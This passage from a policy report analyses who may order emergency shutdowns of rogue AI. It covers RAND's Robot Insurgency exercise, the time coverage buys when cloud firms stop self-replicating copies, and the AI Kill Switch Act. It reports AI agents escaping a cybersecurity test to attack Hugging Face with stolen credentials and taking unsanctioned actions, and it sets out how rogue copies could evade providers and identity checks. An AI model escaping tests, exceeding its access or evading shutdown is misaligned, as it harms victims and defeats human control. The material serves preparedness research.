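OpenAI's response in September widened in the same way, and people made the larger decision. Days after staff ended the run that had reached the chatbot, the company paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It was the second such pause of the summer. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. The few days' delay before the wider pause probably did little harm, since staff had already stopped the one run they knew about, although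 other agents could have used the same gap in the meantime.

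## What deliberation contributes

People use some of the time they spend conferring to avoid mistakes, and this is the main objection to acting without asking. This report has so far treated that time only as a drawback. The formula for when a stop is worth the harm it causes depends on estimates that a person deciding alone and in a hurry can get badly wrong.

Deliberation means exchanging evidence and reasons before a decision. It has four functions here, and people can carry out parts of each at different times.

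| Function | Before an incident | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is behind an attack | Make agents identifiable; choose steps that make sense whoever the attacker is | Trace the traffic and accounts | Establish the cause and any intent |
| Testing the evidence against dissent | Set thresholds; try the monitor on simulated attacks; protect people who disagree | Check this particular alarm | Find out whether the alarm was right and correct the rule |
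| Weighing harm to bystanders | List which hospitals, utilities and firms depend on which machines | Check what is running today | Count the damage and compensate for it |
| Making the decision acceptable to those it binds | Publish the rule and hear objections | Tell the people affected | Explain the stop and hear appeals |

Defenders have to trace an attack and check alarms during the incident, but they can do most of the weighing of harm earlier. For example, a provider can find out months ahead which hospitals use which data center, and then needs only to check what has changed.

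It is hard to win acceptance during a crisis. *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015) treats an emergency as a claim that particular people make to an audience, which may accept, ignore or reject it. An authority that shuts down a data center makes such a claim to thousands of customers, and an hour's meeting among officials does little to persuade them. A rule published beforehand, like the thresholds for trading halts, gives customers a chance to object before it is used.

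### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has run an exercise on how a government might handle the work that remains. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes four runs of this two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

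In the first turn, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives, and the agents did not communicate.

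The players' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Supposed attacker | Response the players favored | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing; China is the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
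| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to prevent its spread | Rapid cooperation |

The players thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it to help lock down the world's networks. If they guessed wrong, they might have lost a partner they needed or started a war.

Yet their discussion did not identify the attacker. The people who wrote the scenario supplied the answer, which in reality would have to come from investigators. The invented week between turns was fairly realistic, since OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the intrusion ended.

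Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps worth taking whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center is a stop, so a holder could order it before anyone had identified the attacker, while retaliation would have to wait. But a holder could still regret the order, because isolation cuts off the data center's customers, and does so needlessly if the data center was never compromised.

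In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how to shut down only those. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors as a starting point for deciding what to protect or unplug. They were also unsure how much their emergency measures would damage the economy. Officials could work out most of this in peacetime.

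The players found other capabilities missing:

- rapid analysis of AI models, including ways to trace an attack and tell an accident from a deliberate act
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China, set up before any crisis
- a way to counterattack the rogue AI, for which they considered everything from isolating one data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons
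- secure communications, since players in one run thought the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet infrastructure

They also wanted written plans for targeted shutdowns, international cooperation and messages to the public. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defense, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

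An exercise like this can expose questions that nobody has prepared for. It can't show whether discussion improved the players' advice, because no group had to decide without it. RAND chose the attacker and the pace of events, so the exercise gives no estimate of how long an investigation would take. RAND also asked players what they wished they had, without making them give anything up to get it, which tends to produce a long list. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts.

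RAND could learn more by randomly giving half its groups a ready-made shutdown plan and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 crisis games that similarly varied what experienced players knew about a rival power's use of AI. Smith and colleagues expect to give some future players prepared plans to criticize.

### What RAND recommends settling in advance

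Three months before it published the exercise, RAND issued advice on preparing for a loss of control, which it defined as a case where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the people on duty have to debate whether there is an emergency before they can discuss how to respond.

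Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments track compute and consider requiring developers to report incidents. OpenAI's half-hour rule is an escalation protocol, but the company adopted it a year later, after an attack.

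The same report calls for disclosure channels and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. These would help dissenters challenge the evidence, though probably not within an hour. But a colleague who disagreed with OpenAI's on-call team in June would have had eleven days to take the matter to someone else before the agents reached the open internet.

Good preparation does not make up for late detection. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

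### Rehearsed rules or executive discretion

Scholars debated speed and deliberation long before rogue AI was a practical concern, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons and terrorism. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, argues that people need not choose between thinking and acting. Hadfield's (2011) review, which shares the book's title, explains that Scarry counts habits, laws and protocols as a form of thought, because people can work them out and practice them beforehand. In remarks reprinted by The Fortnightly Review, Scarry says that "we build all the deliberation into the protocols" and can then act very quickly.

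Honig (2014) describes several of Scarry's examples in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*. People who have learned CPR can start it on a stranger without looking for an expert. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, have contracts to help each other in floods, fires and droughts, and they hold exercises every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, since otherwise everyone might bring a shovel when a rope is also needed. Scarry does not object to authority granted in advance. According to The Christian Century, some of her examples depend on clear lines of authority and allow very brief limits on people's rights.

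Scarry also defends procedures that deliberately slow people down. She argues that the US Constitution involves Congress in decisions about war because persuading it takes effort. In an extract published by Amnesty International USA, she rejects the claim that the speed of modern life requires the public to step aside. Her two kinds of procedure suit different kinds of AI shutdown. Pausing one AI session is closer to CPR, where waiting for permission could defeat the purpose. Closing every large data center in a country would affect so many people that Scarry would presumably want a legislature to debate it first.

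Secret plans also have a practical weakness, because the people they depend on can't practice them. In Honig's account, Scarry points out that US emergency plans give certain officials badges entitling them to pass through a traffic jam, but the public has never heard of these plans, so nobody has practiced making way. An engineer ordered to shut down a data center, under a power nobody has mentioned before, might similarly stop to call a lawyer.

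The legal scholar Stephen Holmes reaches a similar view in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), where he recalls two nurses preparing a blood transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and read both again. They did this even though time was short, because people under pressure make avoidable mistakes, some of them fatal.

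Holmes argues that rules protect people from panic and from fixating on one danger while missing another. A team can rehearse a rule together, which it cannot do with one leader's discretion. Holmes also cites a five-step checklist that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. That result is better evidence than an anecdote, but hospitals see the same problem thousands of times and can learn which rules work.

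In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend deference to the executive in emergencies. They argue that judges should accept the government's position as long as it has any rational basis, because courts have limited information and expertise and are unlikely to choose better security policies (reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium*, 2007). They also argue that the executive can act more quickly and decisively than Congress or the courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). They warn that "procedural excess can be disastrous" when time is short, in a passage quoted by Holmes.

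These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Posner and Vermeule are mainly concerned with who should review a government's choice, and Scarry and Holmes with how anyone should make one. A government could follow a rehearsed protocol during an incident, and judges could wait until it was over before reviewing the government's actions. The positions still conflict over enforcement, because Holmes wants rules that the executive cannot revise or ignore at will, and someone outside the executive has to enforce them.

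Posner and Vermeule respond to the concern about panic by arguing that fear can help overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. OpenAI's experience in June gives them some support, since its on-call team reacted too little. But RAND's players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Technicians who see many false alarms may well underreact, while a cabinet that has just learned of 26 deaths may overreact. A rule that sets both a deadline and a limit on the stop guards against both errors.

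Posner and Vermeule's argument from competence is harder to apply to rogue AI, because the developer or operator usually knows more than the government. RAND's players noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies and that officials would depend on network owners for information. If the best-informed party deserves deference, it may be a company that deserves it. But Posner and Vermeule assume a government that seeks the welfare of the whole population, and a company has narrower aims.

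They also assume that a well-functioning government has already taken every measure that improves security without reducing liberty. Holmes thinks the idea of a tradeoff hides the ways liberty adds to security. Protecting whistleblowers at AI developers would be one of these ways. A government that does not know which machines it would need to shut down can also improve security just by finding out.

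### A known attack and a new one

Suppose an agent contacts an outside server during a supposedly offline test, and a rule requires ending the run. Both camps would end it at once, and Posner and Vermeule would see no use for a judge. Holmes calls this kind of rule a first-order rule, one that prescribes the action itself, like a rule to wash your hands before inserting a stent.

There might even be time for a second person to confirm the target of a stop, a check like the nurses' routine. This might take 30 seconds, a delay that would matter little unless the AI spread about as fast as Slammer. For an AI that fast, people would have to build the check into the software beforehand.

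A prepared rule can be wrong for a new kind of attack. For example, commercial AI models refuse to handle attack code, which is often sensible, but in July this obstructed Hugging Face's own investigation. In RAND's scenario, a standing plan that treated any huge cyberattack as Chinese would have done far more damage.

Posner and Vermeule would trust the executive to adapt. Holmes replies that speed and secrecy help more in carrying out a policy than in judging an unfamiliar threat. To judge such threats, he recommends second-order rules, which prescribe how to decide, such as always getting a second opinion before major surgery. But his main example is nuclear terrorism, which he expects to remain a threat for decades and which leaves time for second opinions. A rogue AI could be both unfamiliar and fast, in which case the prepared action may be wrong and a second opinion may come too late.

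Scarry's approach is also limited here, because people can rehearse only what they expect. Honig contrasts Scarry's examples with AIDS in the 1980s, an unprecedented emergency that the US government met with indifference, so activists had to press for a response. Giving the executive power to act faster would have achieved little while it did not see AIDS as an emergency.

For an attack that is both new and fast, the best rule to prepare in advance may be one that only gives people time to deliberate, such as a default stop, provided it halts enough of the activity. If an agent runs on one company's servers, pausing it there gives people that time. But if independent copies are running elsewhere and doubling every six hours, their number will grow by nearly 60 percent during a four-hour meeting, unless someone can halt most of them before the meeting starts.

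## Why coordination favors a few holders

Halting most copies of a rogue AI before people can meet to discuss it requires control of most of the machines running them. The third step of the argument is that only a few holders of authority can stop enough sites together. Whether that is true depends on how many of the machines those few control, how much time that control saves, and whether many small holders could do as well.

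### How much time coverage buys

Suppose again that the number of copies doubles every six hours, and that each copy tries to spread to machines chosen at random. A holder with coverage c stops every copy on its machines and blocks new ones there. A share 1 − c of the copies survives. The survivors keep trying at the old rate, but only a share 1 − c of their attempts reaches a machine where a copy can run. If T is the old doubling time, the new one is

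T/(1 − c)

To return to its old size, the population must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c). The time gained is therefore

T/(1 − c) × log₂(1/(1 − c))

With 65 percent coverage, 35 percent of the copies survive, their doubling time rises to about 17 hours, and the population returns to its old size in about 26 hours. The last column of the table assumes that the AI tries only machines the holder does not control, so the survivors keep doubling every six hours.

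| Coverage | Copies that survive | New doubling time | Time gained, random spread | Time gained, uncovered machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 65% | 35% | 17 hours | 26 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 20% | 30 hours | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 95% | 5% | 5 days | 22 days | 26 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 25 days | 166 days | 40 hours |

Raising the holder's share of machines from 65 to 95 percent makes the time gained 20 times as long if the AI spreads at random, but less than three times as long if it avoids the holder's machines. Avoiding them might not be hard, since an AI could learn which providers to avoid by tracking where its copies keep disappearing.

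The table assumes that enough free machines always exist outside the holder's control. If those machines could not run as many copies as existed before the stop, the population would never return to its old size. That could well happen with a large model, because few private owners have suitable idle processors.

It also assumes that the holder recognizes every copy on its machines. If a holder with 95 percent coverage recognizes only 70 percent of them, its effective coverage is about 67 percent (0.95 × 0.70). The holder could instead switch off everything it runs, but that would cut off every customer.

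### Twenty large networks against thousands of small ones

Research on computer worms provides the best evidence that a few holders can do what thousands cannot. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion internet addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They ran at least 100 simulations of each defense. To measure how well it handled a bad outbreak, they used the level of infection that 95 percent of the runs stayed below after 24 hours.

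"Internet Quarantine" compared two defenses against a computer worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, so it needs a new entry for every infection. Content filtering drops any traffic that matches the worm's pattern, so one pattern works against every infected machine. If the whole internet took part, defenders could keep infections to 1 percent by reacting within 20 minutes with address blocking or within two hours with content filtering. Against a worm that tried addresses ten times as fast, they had to react within 3 minutes with blocking or 18 minutes with filtering to keep infections to 10 percent.

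The whole internet would never take part, so Moore and colleagues also tested partial participation. They used a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet on the day of the 2001 Code Red outbreak, and placed on it about 339,000 machines that the worm had infected. The results below are for content filtering that starts after two hours.

| Who filters | Routes between vulnerable machines that pass through a filter | Machines infected after 24 hours |
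|---|---|---|
| A random 75% of networks (about 8,700), each filtering only its own customers' traffic | 74.6% | More than 25% |
| The 20 largest internet providers | 95.0% | A minority |
| The 40 largest internet providers | 98.2% | Less than 5% |

Large providers are so effective at containing worms because they carry other networks' traffic. They can block a worm traveling between two networks that have no filters of their own, whereas a small network can filter only what enters or leaves it.

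Even so, filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep a faster worm, with each infected machine trying 100 addresses a second, from infecting at least 18 percent, even if the providers reacted in under a second. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3 percent of routes between networks that bypassed the filters. In their table, the share is 1.1 percent when counted between individual machines, which is still very small for the damage it allowed.

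The study supports coordination among dozens of companies, which is much less concentrated than giving a single holder the power to shut things down. Its findings also depend on the worm's traffic looking the same everywhere. Model weights sent over an encrypted connection would probably look like any other large download, so a network operator might not notice them. Cloud firms can look for a running copy on their own machines, but they aren't positioned between other people's machines as large networks are. Amazon, for example, can stop a copy on its own servers but can do little about one on a university's.

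### Who owns the machines

Three American companies dominate the cloud market. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports estimates by the market analysts Synergy Research Group that Amazon received 26 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their combined share of 61 percent is slightly below the 63 percent that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier, because newer companies are growing quickly.

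Suppose that each company's share of revenue equals its coverage, and that copies spread at random and double every six hours. Amazon acting alone would gain 3.5 hours, Microsoft 2.3 hours and Google 1.8 hours, less than eight hours in all. Acting together, the three would gain 21 hours. They would also have to act at the same time. If Amazon stopped its copies a day after the other two, there would then be about twice as many copies as if all three had acted at once.

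This is a good argument for coordination but a weaker one for putting a single authority in charge. Three companies that had agreed on the same trigger could act together without a central authority.

Covering much more of the market than the big three hold would require many more companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), a French trade report, gives Oracle and Alibaba 4 percent each, SpaceX/xAI 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 percent each. TelecomTV lists twelve more companies with about 1 percent each. Including the big three, these 20 companies have about 88 percent of the market. Seven of them are Chinese, and without those the total falls to about 78 percent. A 78 percent share would gain two and a half days, compared with 22 days at 95 percent.

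Revenue is only a rough guide to who controls the machines. Anthropic appears in the ranking because it sells access to its models, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it rents most of its compute, mainly from Amazon and Google. Including all three therefore counts some machines twice.

For a large model, ownership of AI chips matters more. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put their share at about two thirds. The estimates depend partly on financial disclosures and analysts' figures, and a significant minority of chips belongs to owners Epoch AI has not identified.

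The big companies have a smaller share of computing in general, which a small model or a conventional worm could use. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) cites a Synergy estimate that the operators of the largest data centers have about 41 percent of data-center capacity worldwide. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that cloud providers together ran 36 percent of computing workloads in 2025, and that machines on companies' own premises ran the same share.

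| What the share measures | Who has it | Share | Time gained, random spread | Time gained, uncovered machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | Five US companies | 71% | 37 hours | 11 hours |
| Cloud revenue | Three US companies | 61% | 21 hours | 8 hours |
| Data-center capacity | Operators of the largest data centers | 41% | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| All workloads | All cloud providers | 36% | 6 hours | 4 hours |

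Chip production is even more concentrated. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialized processors that run large models. But a manufacturer can switch off a chip it has sold only if it built in a way to do so.

### Cloud firms as enforcers

The case for using cloud firms to enforce AI rules predates the recent incidents. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out compute should secure AI systems, keep records of customers' use, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Under the proposal, enforcement could mean refusing service to an unlicensed developer or disabling an AI system that nobody can control, such as one that behaves like a computer worm.

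Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and block illicit transfers. Heim and colleagues think cloud firms could do the same without reading customers' data. A provider could probably tell from billing records and basic measurements of hardware use whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used.

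The proposal would help to find a large training run, but a rogue copy would look much like any other customer running a model and could be too small to attract attention. The proposal focuses on customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while 100 copies at a hypothetical $10 an hour each would cost about $730,000 a month. A cloud firm would probably need the developer or a victim to tell it which accounts to close.

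Cloud firms can be a useful backup when they know which customer to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a developer could not or would not stop its own model, the cloud firm hosting it could.

Newer training methods could weaken this concentration by letting developers spread one training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that more organizations will be able to train advanced models, but that the largest cloud companies will keep their lead because they can adopt the same methods and still have more chips. This is reassuring about who will train the next leading model, but it is less relevant to rogue copies, because running a copy takes far less compute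 than training the model did.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks could make it harder for a rogue AI to open new accounts. In October 2023, President Biden signed US Executive Order 14110, which called on cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for this in January 2024.

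President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to report training runs. But identity checks have a separate basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021, which requires the Commerce Department to mandate them for foreign customers of US cloud services. The 2024 proposal does not bind any provider unless the department adopts it as a final rule.

Even a final rule would leave gaps. It would cover only foreign customers, so a rogue AI could evade it by claiming to be American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers, but only those who use as much compute as leading developers do. A rogue AI could also persuade or pay a person to open an account, or break into an account whose owner has already passed the check.

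### What lies beyond reach

The largest gap in any one government's control is machines abroad. Estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) place roughly half of the world's data-center capacity in the United States. Much of the rest is in China, where Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu are large providers. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules. Their warning is about ordinary companies, but a rogue AI would have the same reason to move and, with no office or staff, could do so more easily.

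Cloud firms also cannot reach privately owned machines, and most of the machines' owners have no one watching for rogue copies at night.

Stolen access causes a different problem, even when the machine belongs to a cloud firm that can stop it. In July, OpenAI's agents used real credentials to get into other companies' services. Closing a compromised account also cuts off its rightful owner, so the provider has to separate the intruder's activity from the customer's or accept the damage.

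Openly released weights make rogue copies harder to recognize. A rogue AI could run the same GLM-5.2 weights that Hugging Face used in its investigation, so finding them on a machine would not show that the copy was rogue. A cloud firm could still stop a rogue copy on its own servers, but it would have to identify the copy by its behavior.

An agent that can switch models is even harder to reach, because owning 71 percent of AI compute does little to help find a program that doesn't need AI chips.

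### Three ways to reach everything at once

If targeted stops miss too many machines, a government might consider hitting all of them. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He assumes an AI that has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

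The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may well have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

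Nuclear electromagnetic pulses could cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while copies of it on shielded machines survived. Other nuclear powers would be unable to tell the detonations from a first strike. Vermeer notes that if officials knew where the important data centers were, they could cut the power to them instead.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating online, but it would also greatly harm everyone else who depends on it. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

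- The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to route traffic. Nearly all of them would have to do it together. Most are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- The operators of the root servers for DNS, the internet's address directory, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.
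- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the submarine cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

The DNS option has the fewest holders, and Vermeer thinks it might be the easiest to carry out. But concentrated control of DNS would probably do little against a capable AI, which could store numerical addresses and use them directly. Other servers also keep copies of the records, so most lookups would start failing only after about a day.

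None of the shutdowns would remove copies that were already running. People would have to find and delete them, and organize the search without the internet.

The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves widely and use up the processors the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt down its copies and delete them. Both kinds would have to break into machines and keep running there against a capable opponent. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Restrictions that kept a hunter under human control could also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

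Concentration would let the hunters' owners run these programs on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather stolen processors one by one. Vermeer considers them more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but highly speculative.

His paper does not directly test the proposal for concentrated authority. It leaves out narrower measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to particular data centers, and considers only what one country could do at short notice. Within those limits, he finds no reliable option. He recommends arranging cooperation beforehand so that local, regional and national responders can act together quickly. That supports standing authority, but spread among many holders rather than a few.

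### The copies that survive

Even a well-coordinated stop by the largest cloud firms would leave copies that someone else has to remove. The population shrinks only if defenders remove the average copy before it can produce another one. With a doubling time of T, the average copy must therefore last less than

T/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, defenders have to find and remove each one within about nine hours on average. When copies spread at random, 65 percent coverage extends that limit to 25 hours, and 95 percent coverage extends it to about a week, a limit that a hospital or university with a small technical staff might meet.

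If an AI avoids the covered machines, the limit stays at 9 hours, however much the cloud firms control. A stop by those firms still helps, because 95 percent coverage leaves only one copy in 20 to find. But the operators of machines that no large holder controls have to find the remaining copies, and they need standing authority over those machines at least as much as Amazon or Microsoft needs it over its own.

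## Who may order a stop under present laws and bills

A university that finds a rogue copy on its own server can usually switch it off without consulting any law. Law matters when the people who control a machine refuse to stop it, don't know that they should, or never built a way to do so. Few governments have given anyone the power to order a stop in those cases, and where they have, an official still has to decide on each one.

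### The AI Kill Switch Act

The fullest American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

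- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary would update these definitions every year. A company that met them would need the technical ability to do four things:

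- stop the system from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how the last differs from the first. If both mean only that the model stops answering, an agent's program could continue using another company's model. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

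The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

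Perez's criticism that the bill responds to a completed incident instead of imminent harm is fair for the second event, but the other three require no harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover a coding assistant that misunderstands a request and rewrites the wrong file. The Secretary could therefore issue an order early if the government knew what had happened. But a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, that is time for 60 doublings. The Secretary could act before receiving the report, but would then usually depend on a victim to alert the government.

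An order would then go through these steps:

1. The Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary determines that an incident has occurred and orders a response in proportion to it.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and operating records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has complied. The bill sets no deadline in hours, only "as soon as practicable" for preserving records, warning users and confirming.
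4. The department verifies the stop through an audit, the system's records or an inspection.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and doesn't mention suspending the order until then, though federal appeals courts can generally do that. Only the company could use these routes, not others affected by the order, such as a hospital whose software relied on the model.

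Seven days could therefore pass before the Secretary had to admit a mistake. A company that only just met the revenue condition would lose about $10 million in sales if it were wrongly shut down for a week, and its customers could have losses too.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The larger sum is about 15 days' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only three and a half hours' revenue for one with $50 billion. The Secretary could impose it only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, so it could deter a refusal but not end one quickly. Having the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the order might be faster. The government would have no switch of its own, so, as the German broadcaster DW points out, the law would still rely on private companies' cooperation.

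### Incidents the bill might miss

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's text probably does not cover that attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means adversarial testing in a controlled environment.

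The government could argue that the agents left the controlled environment when they reached the open internet, and that nobody had planned an attack on a real company as part of the test. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the test was running throughout.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no sales, so OpenAI would meet the revenue condition only if its earlier models counted as the same technology. OpenAI would have good grounds to contest an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

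Some exclusion for tests is sensible, because researchers provoke bad behavior on purpose and every successful test might otherwise be a reportable incident. But the July attack, the agent that reached a chatbot in September and AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions all began in tests. An exclusion that ended as soon as a system acted outside its test environment would protect ordinary research while keeping these cases reportable.

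Lieu's office also cites the June 2026 export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. It fits the text no better because, by Perez's account, the government objected to a way people could bypass the models' safeguards, not to anything the models had done.

Most cloud hosts are also outside the bill. It might cover a cloud firm that sells access to another company's model through its own service, if the firm earned enough that way. Firms that only rent out servers would not be covered, nor would a thief who had stolen the weights. The Secretary could therefore order the developer to stop its own service, but could not use the bill to order a server rental firm to shut down stolen copies running on its machines.

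The bill does not make orders expire or say what a company must show before it may restart. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order, but a company that had missed the 48-hour and 60-day deadlines would have no way left under the bill to challenge it. Perez proposes that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and that each order state the conditions for restarting.

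The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company repairs the defect within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September. If a switch failed in the same way during an ordered shutdown, a company that met the repair deadline might pay nothing. Regular drills would reveal many such defects beforehand, but the bill does not require them.

### Leaving the switch with the company

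Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch."

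Both bills would require a shutdown switch, but they differ on who may order its use. Kennedy's bill would be enough when a company wants to stop its model and needs a way to do so. It would not compel a company that thinks the alarm is false or does not want to lose the revenue. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but both bills would provide one, so the poll does not settle who should control it.

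On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that three AI bills were in Congress with no timetable for votes.

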